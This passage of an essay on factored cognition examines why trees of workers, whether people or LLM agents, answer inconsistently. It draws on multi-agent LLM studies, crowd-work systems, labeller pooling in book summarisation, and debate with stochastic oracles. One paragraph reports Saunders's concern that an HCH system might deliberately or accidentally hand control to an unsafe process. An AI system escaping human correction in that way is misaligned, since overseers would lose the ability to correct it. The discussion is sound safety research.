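*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests groups of agents on 65 decisions, using a method from social psychology. In one task, the agents must choose where to send people during a flood. All of them receive seven facts that favour the wrong places, and each of four agents also receives one fact of its own, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the combined facts reveal the right choice, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

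Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent start by disclosing everything it knew. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them, so missing context explains nearly all the failures on these tasks.

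The size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They generated 57 of the 65 automatically, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when each agent had only its own share and hadn't yet discussed it with the others. The decisive facts are rarely hidden so neatly in ordinary tasks. But these agents could talk for many rounds, whereas workers in a tree can't talk to each other and depend on whoever splits the question to ask for the right fact.

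Li and colleagues also tried three of the tasks on groups of people:

| | Human groups | Groups of GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of the facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Own share of the facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

When given all the facts, the agents did better than the people. But dividing the facts lowered the agents' scores by 50 points, even after discussion, and the people's by only about 22. The people pooled their facts better than the identical agents did, despite any difficulties caused by their differences. This doesn't show that diversity helped them, because people may just be better at asking what others know.

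Another test made the agents less alike by instructing some of them to disagree. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Differences between agents can bring out a hidden fact or disrupt a group that was already sharing information well.

### The same text, read by different models

The reverse control keeps the text fixed and changes the reader. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, includes a small version. Three further models received the final answer from a failed run, the correct answer, and the same definitions of each type of failure, but they disagreed about some details of what had gone wrong. Different readers can thus disagree even with identical information, as Ought's judges did, although here too the final answers may have left out information that would have settled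 the question.

Together, the experiments suggest that missing context can make even identical workers misunderstand each other, and that different workers can disagree even when they see the same information. The experiments do not give a general ratio between the two effects, because a researcher can make either one larger by choosing tasks with better-hidden facts or vaguer definitions.

### When more context doesn't help

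Missing context is only part of the problem, since providing all of it worked poorly in one test. In *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026), a coordinating model supervised three agents that were all writing algorithms. When it had the agents' pooled histories, it gave them correct guidance 52.5% of the time, and its errors often came from confusing one agent's task with another's. When it could focus on one agent at a time, its accuracy was 37.7 points higher. The Relay player who opened a ten-page document had a similar problem, because all the relevant context was there but hard to find.

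*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) reports the opposite experience with a system that writes security reports. A single model writing a whole report would contradict on page eight what it had written on page three. Splitting the work among six agents helped, but giving them all access to one shared record improved the reports more than anything else the developers tried. The developers say they observed this while building the system and ran no controlled comparison. Still, the single model's contradictions show that one worker with access to the whole text can also be inconsistent.

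Making workers' answers more alike can also hurt performance if taken too far. *Context Learning for Multi-Agent Discussion* (2026) varied how strongly agents' contexts constrain each other. Stronger constraints made the agents' answers more alike. As the constraints got stronger, performance first rose and then fell, in groups of 4 to 64 agents. This fits the variance model, in which agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy when workers share the same errors.

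### Systems in practical use

Companies already use groups of agents for ordinary work, but they usually design them to perform well, so several things change at once, as they did in Ought's experiments. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search the web separately and report back. This system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Dividing work among agents with separate contexts can help a great deal when the parts are independent, as when finding the board members of many companies.

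Dividing the task also let the system do far more work. In a separate test of finding obscure information online, the amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the 90.2% may therefore be due to extra work, just as part of Relay's failure may be due to too little time. The lead agent also ran on a different model from the subagents, so the agents were not all copies of one model.

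In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, early versions of the lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The subagents ran on the same model, but they didn't know what the lead agent meant or what the others were doing. Anthropic considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

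Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 runs of seven systems. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to the system's design, 32.3% to problems between agents and 23.5% to inadequate checking. Changing a system's design while keeping the same model improved its results by up to 15.6%, so at least some failures came from how the builders had organised the agents. The experts who applied the categories agreed closely (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which suggests the categories are reasonably clear. But the categories don't separate missing context from differences between agents. The main analysis also doesn't include single agents doing the same tasks, and they might have made some of the same mistakes.

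### How far models can stand in for people

Instances of one model are more alike than any two people, but they aren't perfect copies in the variance model's sense. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, which adds occasional noise, so two instances may choose different conventions even if they start with the same text.

Models also have weaknesses that a careful person might not share. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, weaker agents often agreed on a popular choice before anyone had mentioned the decisive facts. A human worker who knew that her colleagues had different information might ask for it. A tree of human copies could then do better than a group of identical agents, even if both lacked the same context. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may collaborate better.

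The tasks also barely test disagreements about values, because a maze has a correct route and the flood exercise has a correct destination. They can't show what happens when one worker considers a risk acceptable and another doesn't. Mixed groups of models may not reproduce such disagreements either, since developers train many models on similar text and for similar purposes. The results are therefore better evidence about missing context, which researchers can control precisely, than about the effect of replacing one person with many.

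### An experiment that could separate the causes

The missing human experiment would have several people rate the same steps, then rate them again some weeks later. The differences between each person's two ratings would show how much one person's judgment varies from one occasion to another. The differences between people would show how much their general leanings and their reactions to particular steps add to that variation. The researchers would also vary context separately by letting some of the raters read the whole review first.

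Suppose, as in the example above, that two people who see only one step typically differ by 29 points, and that one person's two ratings typically differ by 14. If two people differ by only 16 points after reading the whole review, most of their earlier disagreement came from filling in missing context differently. If they still differ by about 29, they probably have different standards or interpret the question differently, and more context won't help much.

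Ought's 207 depth-2 steps would be enough for a small version of this experiment. At five minutes per step, one person could rate them all once in about 17 hours, or twice in about 35. If five people did this, the researchers could build two kinds of trees from the same ratings. For an argument with four steps, they could build five trees in which one person judged every step and 120 in which a different person judged each step. Both kinds would have the same steps, evidence and pool of judges, so any systematic difference in their verdicts would come from mixing people.

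Memory would be the main difficulty. A judge who remembers her first rating may repeat it and so look more consistent than she is. A judge who sees all four steps of an argument also gains context that Ought tried to withhold. Mixing the 49 arguments together, so that weeks pass between related steps, would reduce both problems. The same person would have to rate the isolated steps before reading the whole review, because she couldn't be expected to forget it afterward. A second group should read the reviews from the start, because otherwise the effect of context would be hard to tell from the effect of practice. To study time as well, the researchers could give some judges two minutes per step and others as long as they like.

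This design covers only the judging of arguments that are already split up. In factored generation, workers write their own subquestions, so two people who start with the same root question soon face different steps. Researchers would have to compare whole trees, some completed by one person and some by many, instead of comparing answers one by one. One person can complete a small tree in about a day's work, and could spread that work over several months, with subquestions from other trees in between.

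## Ways to keep many workers consistent

No single remedy fixes every kind of inconsistency. A shared rulebook can help two workers agree more closely on what counts as "serious", but it won't help a worker who mistakes a question about construction costs for one about running costs. Voting can correct one person's mistake, but not a contradiction between two branches that nobody compares. Most remedies also lose some of the advantages of factored cognition, such as small pieces of work that someone can check alone.

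### Written rules and the overseer's manual

Written rules mainly address differences in standards and working rules. In the transit example, one rule might define a danger as "serious" if it is likely to kill more than one person in ten years. Another might require workers to answer "unknown" when they find no evidence about contaminated soil. The two people surveying tunnel routes would then produce comparable reports.

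William Saunders, who led Ought's film-review study, gave such rules a central place in his account of HCH. He described three ways to picture the human in the tree:

- Mechanical Turk, named after Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Someone hires Bob, who sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or sends subquestions to other hired workers.
- Lookup Table. A research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions. For each one, the team adds the subquestions to ask and some simple code that combines the replies. The "human" is just this table.
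- Overseer's Manual. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split and answer questions. Bob studies it and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows what kind of answers he will give.

In the Overseer's Manual view, Bob still does the work, but Saunders regards him as a compressed lookup table. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could write down the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any of them on request.

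Saunders was asking whether HCH would be safe, and in particular whether it would stay open to human correction. In the Mechanical Turk picture, the case for safety is that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts, and sends messages that others can read. Saunders considered this case incomplete. Such a system might be safer than one with no humans in it, but he would find it hard to trust as it grew, because it might deliberately or accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. He thought that preparation by Alice's team, if done well, could enable the system to avoid such problems, but he left open how much of that preparation is necessary.

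Saunders did not draw this out, but the argument implies that a shared manual can make workers more consistent. Replacing Bob with Carol may change the result if it depends on each worker's good sense, but it matters much less who receives a question if both follow the same manual closely. The manual gives a mixed group a common standard, much as the single human does in HCH. That standard comes from Alice's team, so the tree extends the team's judgment rather than Bob's or Carol's.

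Wei Dai objected that using a lookup table or a manual gives up an advantage of Christiano's approach. Daniel Dewey had favoured that approach because it aims to learn how people reason, so researchers would not have to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. A lookup table returns that work to the researchers, and so does a manual, to the extent that workers merely apply it.

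Saunders agreed "to some extent". With a lookup table, the team needs a way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of work. With a manual, the workers can help, because a worker can notice a typo in a question and answer what the asker meant, whereas a table without an entry for that typo would fail. But if workers each see only a little text, they won't have much to notice. Saunders also thought the team's task would be easier than deriving a compact formal theory of good reasoning, because the team could keep adding to the table. It could add versions of every question with harmless typos, or a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong. He still expected the problem to be tricky, because the team would need methods that could correct any failure in the reasoning.

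His typo example also shows a tension between robustness and consistency. Bob is useful because he can depart from the manual when a case doesn't fit it, but Carol may depart from it differently. If a manual settles 90% of the questions that come up, a tree with 39 subquestions will still contain about four that it doesn't settle, and workers will answer those according to their own habits. A longer manual would cover more cases but take longer to learn, and workers might disagree about which rule applies.

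*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence about how well people follow much shorter instructions. Five students, five administrative staff and one of the researchers wrote requests for Mechanical Turk workers, such as changing a passage to the present tense, and five workers carried out each request. On average, 88% of the responses showed that the worker had understood and made an honest attempt, but only about 71% were free of mistakes. Misunderstandings typically arose when a request had two requirements. For example, when asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse, some workers found only the picture. The requests that succeeded mentioned the licence in their titles.

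Examples can show workers what is wanted more clearly than instructions can. The developers of CrowdForge, a system that splits complex work among paid online workers, found this when they asked workers to write the opening of a news story about a scientific paper. Workers struggled when given the whole paper and asked for its most important point. They did better when given only the paper's abstract, along with another paper's abstract and a news opening based on it. Even so, four raters gave the openings average scores from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7, so workers with the same example still produced work of very different quality.

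### Teams that stay together and notes they can read

Colleagues who work together for months can learn things that aren't in a manual, such as that one of them writes "fine" when she means "barely acceptable". Ought wanted to keep the same participants partly for this reason, although its Mosaic group had not settled on common norms after seven sessions.

A reader of the Relay write-up suggested, more specifically, that every few turns one player should only organise the notes. One of the players replied that people had come up with this idea during the experiment and written it into at least one shared document. It would help in the earlier example, where each player adds a minute of reading to the notes and the chain stops after 55 minutes of useful work. If every fifth player instead spends the whole turn cutting the notes down to one minute of reading, the first four players do 34 minutes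 of work between them, and each later group of four does 30. The chain no longer stalls, and the 14th player takes the total past the 90-minute mark. This assumes that the summary keeps everything later players need, which is hard to ensure for someone who has known the problem for only ten minutes.

Ben Goldhaber, who ran Relay, also learned from watching the players. He now decides what a piece of work should return to whoever asked for it before deciding how to do it. Someone who asks for "one figure, in dollars, for building the northern line" will not receive the line's annual running costs by mistake. Agreed formats also make answers easier to combine. But a form with space for only one figure can hide that the worker found two conflicting estimates, so it also needs space to report the conflict.

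A drawback of a stable team is that its members get to know the larger task. If ten people fill the 781 positions in the earlier example's tree, each fills about 78, which takes nearly 20 hours at fifteen minutes per position. They will probably guess the root question long before they finish. They may also come to share mistaken assumptions that a newcomer would question.

*Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2016) describes research which found that crowd workers form a network and communicate a great deal. Useful habits can spread through this network without the designer's help, but so can misreadings of the instructions. A designer who treats the workers' answers as independent may therefore be too confident when they agree.

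Another option is to have one person do all the pieces. Vaughan describes Jaime Teevan's idea of "selfsourcing", in which someone breaks her own work into small tasks that she can do in isolation. A writer might note down single ideas whenever they occur to her, sort them into groups later, and turn each group into a paragraph. This keeps skill and standards largely the same throughout, but one person has to do all the work, so it can't work for a large tree of subquestions.

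### Passing on more context

An answerer who knows what the asker is trying to decide can often work out what a badly worded question means. The asker could write, "We are comparing what two designs would cost to build. What would the northern line cost?" This adds only one sentence to the original question, and it rules out the reading that produced "$40 million". Vaughan similarly advises telling workers who group items or name their features what the results are for, because this helps them pick out the aspects that matter. Otherwise, two people who both follow the instructions might group complaints about buses differently, one by route and the other by cause.

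Context can also expose contradictions. If the worker on costs and the worker on benefits both see the population forecasts used so far, either can notice that the forecasts conflict.

The simplest cost is reading time. Take the tree with three subquestions per question and three levels below the root, which has 40 positions including the root, and suppose each position has 100 words of text:

| What each worker reads | Words for a worker at the bottom | Words for all 40 workers |
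|---|---|---|
| Her own text | 100 | 4,000 |
| Her own text and that of every position above her | 400 | 14,200 |
| The text of all 40 positions | 4,000 | 160,000 |

Reading upwards takes fairly little work and shows a worker why her question matters, but it doesn't show her what workers on other branches have assumed. Only the last option lets everyone find every contradiction, and the work it requires grows with the square of the number of positions.

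A more serious problem is that the pieces become harder to check. Anyone can check the answer to "What is 300 × 5019?" from the question alone. But to check the answer to "Given the findings so far, is the northern line worth building?", a person must read the findings and judge whether they are right, which may require reading what they were based on. If this happens throughout the tree, every check involves understanding most of the task, which splitting the task was meant to avoid.

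Shared context can also spread a mistake. Suppose a summary at the top of the tree wrongly states that the northern district will gain 20,000 people. Workers who rely on it will agree about how busy the line will be. A checker given the same summary will probably approve their answers, but one who looked up the population separately might catch the error. In a study mentioned in the discussion of Relay, each person passed the next one advice about using a tool. Those who received a theory of how the tool worked sometimes did worse, and the researchers speculated that these people had stopped experimenting too soon.

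However, checking pieces in isolation can make the final result worse. Vaughan describes a test of a computer vision system in which Mottaghi and colleagues replaced one component at a time with people. People were less accurate than the software at classifying small patches of an image, but the whole system performed better with their classifications, evidently because the kind of mistake mattered more than the number. A check that scored each piece separately would have favoured the software.

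Designers can give workers some context without requiring everyone to read everything, for example by letting workers see more than they are allowed to change. In Soylent, a system for editing text with the help of paid workers, a worker sees the entire paragraph but can rewrite only a marked passage. A checker can then concentrate on a small change, although she still needs the paragraph to judge whether it fits.

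Another compromise is to let the pieces overlap. Vaughan describes a captioning system in which several workers hear the same speech but each concentrates on a different, overlapping part. Software combines their fragments into one text within a few seconds. It can line up two fragments by the words they share, and a difference where they overlap suggests that someone misheard. If each worker repeats a quarter of her neighbour's piece, the group does about a quarter more work. Overlap suits speech because speech has a natural order. In a tree of subquestions, the designer would have to guess which branches depend on the same fact and ask about it in each.

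### Voting on an answer or asking what the question meant

Ensembling works well against isolated mistakes, and different voters can also cancel out each other's biases. But it can make results worse when the question is ambiguous.

Suppose the northern line would cost $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run. A worker asks, "Will the line cost more than $100 million?" She means the annual running cost, so the right answer is no. But 60% of the available workers would think she means the construction cost and answer yes. The table compares this question with a clearly worded one on which each worker has a 10% chance of being wrong. In both cases, workers answer independently and the majority answer is used.

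| Number of workers | Clear question: chance of a wrong answer | Ambiguous question: chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 25 | less than 0.001% | 85% |

Extra workers remove nearly all the mistakes on the clear question, but on the ambiguous one they make the more common reading more likely to win. Every worker answers carefully and correctly for the question they had in mind. The vote would have helped the asker if she had meant construction, but she never learns that there was another reading, so she can't tell from the result whether the workers answered the question she meant.

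A worker could resolve the ambiguity in one exchange by asking, "Do you mean the cost of building the line or of running it?" Asking for clarification can also take less work than voting. If five workers answer each of 39 subquestions, the tree needs 195 answers instead of 39. If workers instead ask for clarification on one question in ten, it needs about four extra exchanges.

A worker who asks for clarification has to wait for it, and the person who asked the question may no longer be available. Under the arrangement Ought preferred, a different person takes over the asker's work when a reply arrives, and may not know what the asker meant unless the notes explain it. The asker may also have copied a vague phrase from the question she received, and then she has to consult whoever gave it to her. If there are only two likely readings, the worker can avoid the wait by answering both, as in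 "$400 million to build and $40 million a year to run."

The hardest part is noticing the ambiguity, because someone who first thinks of construction may never realise that the question has another meaning. Using several workers can help if split votes are referred to the asker instead of being settled by majority. In the example, three workers would disagree 72% of the time, and the asker could then explain what she meant. But three workers would also disagree on 27% of the clear questions because of ordinary mistakes. The asker would receive many unnecessary queries unless each worker added a short note, such as "I took this to mean construction", so that she could tell a mistake from a different reading.

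Ought's percentile rule for judges' ratings has the same weakness as a majority vote, because a single combined probability doesn't show when half the judges pictured teenagers and the other half adults. A person who reads and combines all the answers can notice this, but that adds another step that depends on one person's judgment.

Asking again also works differently when workers disagree about values. If the question is whether a risk is "acceptable", the asker may not have had a particular standard in mind. She can choose one for everyone to apply, which makes the answers comparable. If she has no authority to choose, it may be best to pass both answers up the tree, with the standard behind each.

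Workers can agree and still leave out what someone else considers essential. CrowdForge's workers summarised a paper about an artificial music market, which found that social influence helps to decide which songs become popular and that it is hard to predict which songs will succeed. None of the workers' news openings or descriptions of the research mentioned the unpredictability. One of the paper's authors considered it important, but a professional journalist suggested that academics and general readers care about different things. A vote among the workers could not have revealed the omission. Whoever set the task had to decide which audience mattered and tell the workers.

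### How crowd-work systems join the pieces

Several systems for paid online workers combine these remedies, and some of their developers measured the results. In Soylent, Bernstein and colleagues divide an edit into three stages, which they call Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, the system works as follows:

1. About ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The system keeps a passage if at least 20% of them agree on it.
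2. About five other workers see the passage highlighted in its paragraph. They rewrite it and say whether it could go entirely.
3. About five new workers vote to remove rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning.

The software then puts the surviving rewrites back into the original text, choosing the combination that comes closest to the length the author wants. The original paragraph already provides a structure and an argument, so workers don't have to agree on them.

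In tests on five texts, this method shortened them to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these and 15 grammatical ones, which lowered the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20% (18 of 92). The method did better at proofreading. Workers found 33 of 49 errors and the system corrected 29 of those 33, even though 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical.

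In one of the failures, two workers shortened different parts of the same technical sentence, and the results didn't fit together. One cut the main phrase and the other cut the remark in brackets that went with it. Both could see the whole paragraph, but neither knew what the other had cut. Voting on each passage separately doesn't prevent this, because either cut might be fine by itself, so someone would have to read the combined sentence.

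Soylent's proofreading workers also had different tastes from the authors they edited. One author liked to use triple dashes, and the workers changed them. The author made the final decision, and could open a menu that explained the problem and offered up to five alternatives. This is similar to returning an ambiguous question to the asker, and it is practical because the author is waiting for the result and knows what she wants.

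CrowdForge starts without an existing text. To produce an encyclopedia article, one worker writes an outline, others each contribute a fact for one of its sections, and another worker turns the facts for each section into a paragraph. The software simply places the paragraphs one after another, which works because they are fairly independent. The developers made five articles about New York City in this way, each with about 36 small tasks and costing $3.26 on average. Fifteen workers rated each article on a five-point scale:

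| Article | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Written by a group through CrowdForge | 4.01 |
| Written by one worker for similar pay | 3.75 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 3.95 |

The group's articles also varied less in quality, and dividing the writing among many people did not make them noticeably worse overall. However, the comparison included only five group articles and eight by single workers. The ratings covered facts, spelling, structure and personal preference, but not contradictions between sections.

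The outline was the weak point. One worker wrote a bad one, which affected the rest of the article. To make this less likely, the developers collected 20 outlines for an article about an oil spill and had workers merge them in groups of three. When other workers compared merged outlines with the originals, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time. No merged outline did very badly, whereas seven of the originals won at most 35% of their comparisons. The developers concluded that merging can work better than voting, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they compared the merged outlines with all the originals rather than with the ones a vote would have selected.

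CrowdForge keeps its sections separate, but some tasks need a person or a program to keep track of the whole. Vaughan describes Cobi, a system for planning a conference with about 400 papers and 16 parallel tracks. Authors said which papers belonged in the same session as theirs and which should not run at the same time, and software looked for a schedule that met as many of these requests as possible. Authors representing 87% of the papers took part. The organisers could still use their own knowledge to change the schedule, so a few people remained responsible for the overall result.

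Wikipedia and similar projects depend on a few people who know how everything fits together, which limits how much the rest can do. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) describes an attempt to give this role to software, which builds up the overall view from small contributions by people who each see only part of the work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the system and tested it on 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). Existing websites set a high standard on some subjects. Travel sites, for example, put a lot of effort into selecting good resources (Campus Technology, *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing*, 2016).

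The same article describes a related system, Alloy, in which a program learns from people's judgments how to sort information into categories, then sorts much of it automatically. The program applies the same learned rule to every item, which avoids the differences that would appear if each worker sorted a share, but it may also repeat a mistaken category throughout.

These results only partly apply to factored cognition. Ought's write-up of Relay lists two differences. On Mechanical Turk, the designer usually decides in advance how to split the task, so workers don't have to. In projects such as Wikipedia, contributors can spend years becoming experts on a subject, whereas a Relay player had ten minutes.

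Both differences make it easier for crowd workers to be consistent. A designer who fixes the steps can word every question herself, test the wording beforehand, and know how each answer will be used. CrowdForge reduces this control by letting a worker write the outline, and Turkomatic, another crowd system, reduces it further by asking workers to break down the task. In a full decomposition tree, workers write new questions at every level, so nobody can test them all in advance. The designer can still test how people write and read questions in general, which is much the same work Saunders assigned to Alice's team.

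## What a model learns when many people supply the answers

Crowd-work systems use a different person for each piece of work, while iterated amplification ends with one trained model doing all of it. Even if many people wrote the training answers, that model might take the place of the single human the theory assumes, depending on what it learns from answers that disagree.

### An average over people, drawn afresh at each position

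Suppose ten workers each write the same number of training answers, and the model never sees who wrote which. In the usual training method, the model pays a penalty of −log *q* when it gave probability *q* to the answer the worker chose. If a share *p* of the workers answer yes to a question and the model gives yes a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

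This is lowest when *q* = *p*. With enough data, the model therefore learns how the workers split. If six of the ten consider a risk acceptable, it answers yes 60% of the time.

When such a model fills a tree, it samples each position's answer separately, seeing only that position's text, so the tree behaves as if a worker were chosen at random for each position. With ten equally likely workers and five positions, each of the other four positions has a 1/10 chance of getting the same worker as the root. The chance that all five get the same worker is therefore (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. About 30% of the time, all five get different workers.

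The same happens in the three-person example. There, the chance of a yes to "A and B" was 1/3 when one randomly chosen person answered both parts and 1/2 when a different person answered each. Two of the three people accept each part, so the model answers yes to each with probability 2/3, and its tree gives a yes 4/9 of the time. The model's tree is a little more coherent than the mixed tree, but only because the model sometimes samples the same person for both parts.

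Clues in the text can make a model imitate one person's style consistently. Suppose one of the ten workers starts 80% of her questions with "Please estimate", and the other nine start 10% of theirs that way. The phrase raises the probability that she is the author from 10% to 47%, and the model may then be more likely to give the answers she would give.

Whether the model keeps to one style depends on how the developers collected the data. In iterated amplification, a transcript contains one person's subquestions and final answer, so training encourages the model to keep to one style within a position. But if different people asked and answered the subquestions, the style of a question doesn't predict who will answer it, and the model learns to ignore it. Even if each of the other four positions independently matched the root's worker 47% of the time, all five would match only about 5% of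 the time.

### Three repairs, and whose judgment each represents

A developer can make a language model give its most probable answer at every position. Lowering a setting called temperature moves the model toward this gradually. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. A split of 67% to 33% becomes 80% to 20% at a temperature of 0.5, and 97% to 3% at 0.2.

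*Transcendence* (2024) likens low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the experts who supplied the training data. It proves that low-temperature sampling can outperform every expert if the most probable answers are better than the best expert's. Sampling from the learned distribution without lowering the temperature cannot outperform the best expert.

In the three-person example, this method gives yes to A, yes to B and therefore yes at the root. A majority agrees with each part, but two of the three people reject the conclusion. The model can also contradict itself, because the most common answer is no if a worker elsewhere in the tree asks directly whether A and B are both true. Iterated amplification may remove this contradiction by training the model to reproduce the tree's answer, but the model then learns a conclusion that most of the people reject.

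Another fix is to label every training answer with its author. The developer can then build a separate tree for each worker, with the model imitating that worker throughout, and take a majority vote on the root answers. Person 1's tree outputs yes and the other two output no, so the result is no. Each tree approximates HCH for a real person, and the vote represents the majority view of these people after each has thought the question through separately.

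This requires one tree per worker and much more data from each of them. Even if ten people split the 6,000 hours of queries estimated earlier for one task, each has to work for 600 hours. With less data, the model has to predict a worker's answers from other people's, and her tree moves towards the average. This approach also loses the benefit of specialists, because the engineer's tree relies on her own guesses about interest rates.

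The remaining repair is to have all the workers follow one manual when they write the answers the model will be trained on. If the manual settles A and B, everyone gives the same answers and the root answer follows from them. The root answer may be yes under a lenient standard of proof and no under a strict one, but either way it represents the judgment of whoever wrote the manual. On questions the manual doesn't cover, the model again learns the average of the workers' answers.

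| Method | Answer to "A and B" | Whose judgment it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sample each position separately | yes 4/9 of the time | a random mixture of people |
| Most common answer at each position | yes | the majority on each part |
| One worker per tree, then a vote | no | the majority of individuals |
| Answers written to one manual | depends on the manual | the manual's authors |

The right choice depends on why the workers disagree. If they make independent mistakes about facts, taking the most common answer at each position removes many of them before they spread. If they have different values, building one tree per worker is better because it keeps each person's values separate. A manual suits cases where someone has the authority to set the standard.

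### Forty-two labellers and one model

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a model on many people's answers and used it throughout a tree of tasks. The goal was to summarise whole books with versions of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 sections on average. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary remained. The researchers first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but one model for all levels worked better.

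Paid labellers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written summaries. The paper's acknowledgements list 42 labellers by name. They followed written guidelines on coverage, accuracy and coherence, with detailed rules such as using the present tense and marking uncertainty in square brackets. A second labeller often reviewed the work. Summaries were also supposed to give larger themes instead of lists of events, but the guidelines deliberately let each labeller decide how much this mattered.

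The labellers' choices affected the model differently from their written examples. The researchers used the choices to train a reward model, in which the difference between two summaries' rewards predicts the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first. If 60% of labellers prefer the first summary, its reward should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The summarising model is then trained to earn a high reward, minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the model's starting odds of producing the preferred summary rather than the other by *e* to the power 0.41/β. Most of the runs used a β of 0.02, which gives a factor of several hundred million.

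Real training stops well short of this ideal. Still, imitation preserves the minority's 40%, whereas training on rewards pushes it towards zero. Reward training is therefore closer to taking the most common answer at each position than to sampling a random labeller.

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. They agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, each would have sided with the more common view about 89% of the time. Missing context probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, since both had read the whole book. Some of it may come from comparisons so close that even one person would waver.

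During training, labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. So poor work low in a tree can make people's judgments higher up less consistent.

The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 just over 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than people's. Many read like a list of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model saw only part of the chapter and wrote that she was asked for her hand in marriage. The summaries also changed significantly when the program cut the book in different places, even with the temperature at zero. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on one labeller's answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether pooling the labellers' answers made the summaries worse.

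Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so summarising one no longer requires a tree, but pooled judgments are still used. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes training a reward model to approximate human judgment as the general practice in supervising AI on tasks that are hard to check.

### Human judgment as a random oracle

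The same paper offers a way to reason about judges who disagree. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human decides who is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a long set of instructions, M, which calls for human judgment at some steps. They represent the humans as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers any question in one step. (Mosaic's oracles were fully informed participants, which is a different idea.)

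In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The paper also studies a "stochastic oracle", which answers yes with a fixed probability for each question and draws a new answer every time. The debate then works as follows:

1. Debater A claims that M would answer yes at least two-thirds of the time. Debater B disputes this.
2. At each step, A states the probability that the next result is yes. Random numbers from both debaters then determine the result.
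3. B can stop the debate and challenge A's latest probability. If the step calls for human judgment, the question goes to many people, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability.
4. If B never objects, the last result stands.

In the paper's example, the debaters review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A excludes a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If debater B objects, A wins when about three-quarters of the raters see the flaw. A only has to predict what share of people will see a flaw, and does not have to settle whether the study has one.

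A large population of judges satisfies the assumption if each query goes to a newly drawn judge who answers alone. The probability of yes is then the share of judges who would say yes. The assumption fails if one judge answers several queries in the same debate, or if judges discuss their answers. Random draws make disagreement easy to handle mathematically but produce the same mixture of people as the pooled model.

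The theory covers questions that M answers correctly more than two-thirds of the time. In the three-person example, if M queries one random person about A and another about B, it answers yes 4/9 of the time, so neither yes nor no is frequent enough to count as correct. The designer could instead have M query many people about each part and take the majority, which almost always gives yes, or query many people about whether A and B are both true, which almost always gives no. A debate can check that the debaters followed either procedure, but the designer still has to choose which one to use.

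Separate draws also lose information about which opinions go together. In another group of three, two people accept both A and B and the third rejects both. Two-thirds accept A and two-thirds accept B, as before, but now a majority also accepts the conclusion. A tree that draws a new judge for each part answers yes 4/9 of the time in both groups, so its results can't show whether a majority accepts the conclusion.

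Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit how sensitive M may be to the judges' answers. If no judge's answer changes in probability by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K points. K can be about 39 when M requires 39 separate answers all to be yes, but is only about 5 when M takes the majority of 39 answers to the same question. The number of human answers needed to settle a challenge grows with the square of K, so the first design needs about 60 times as many as the second.

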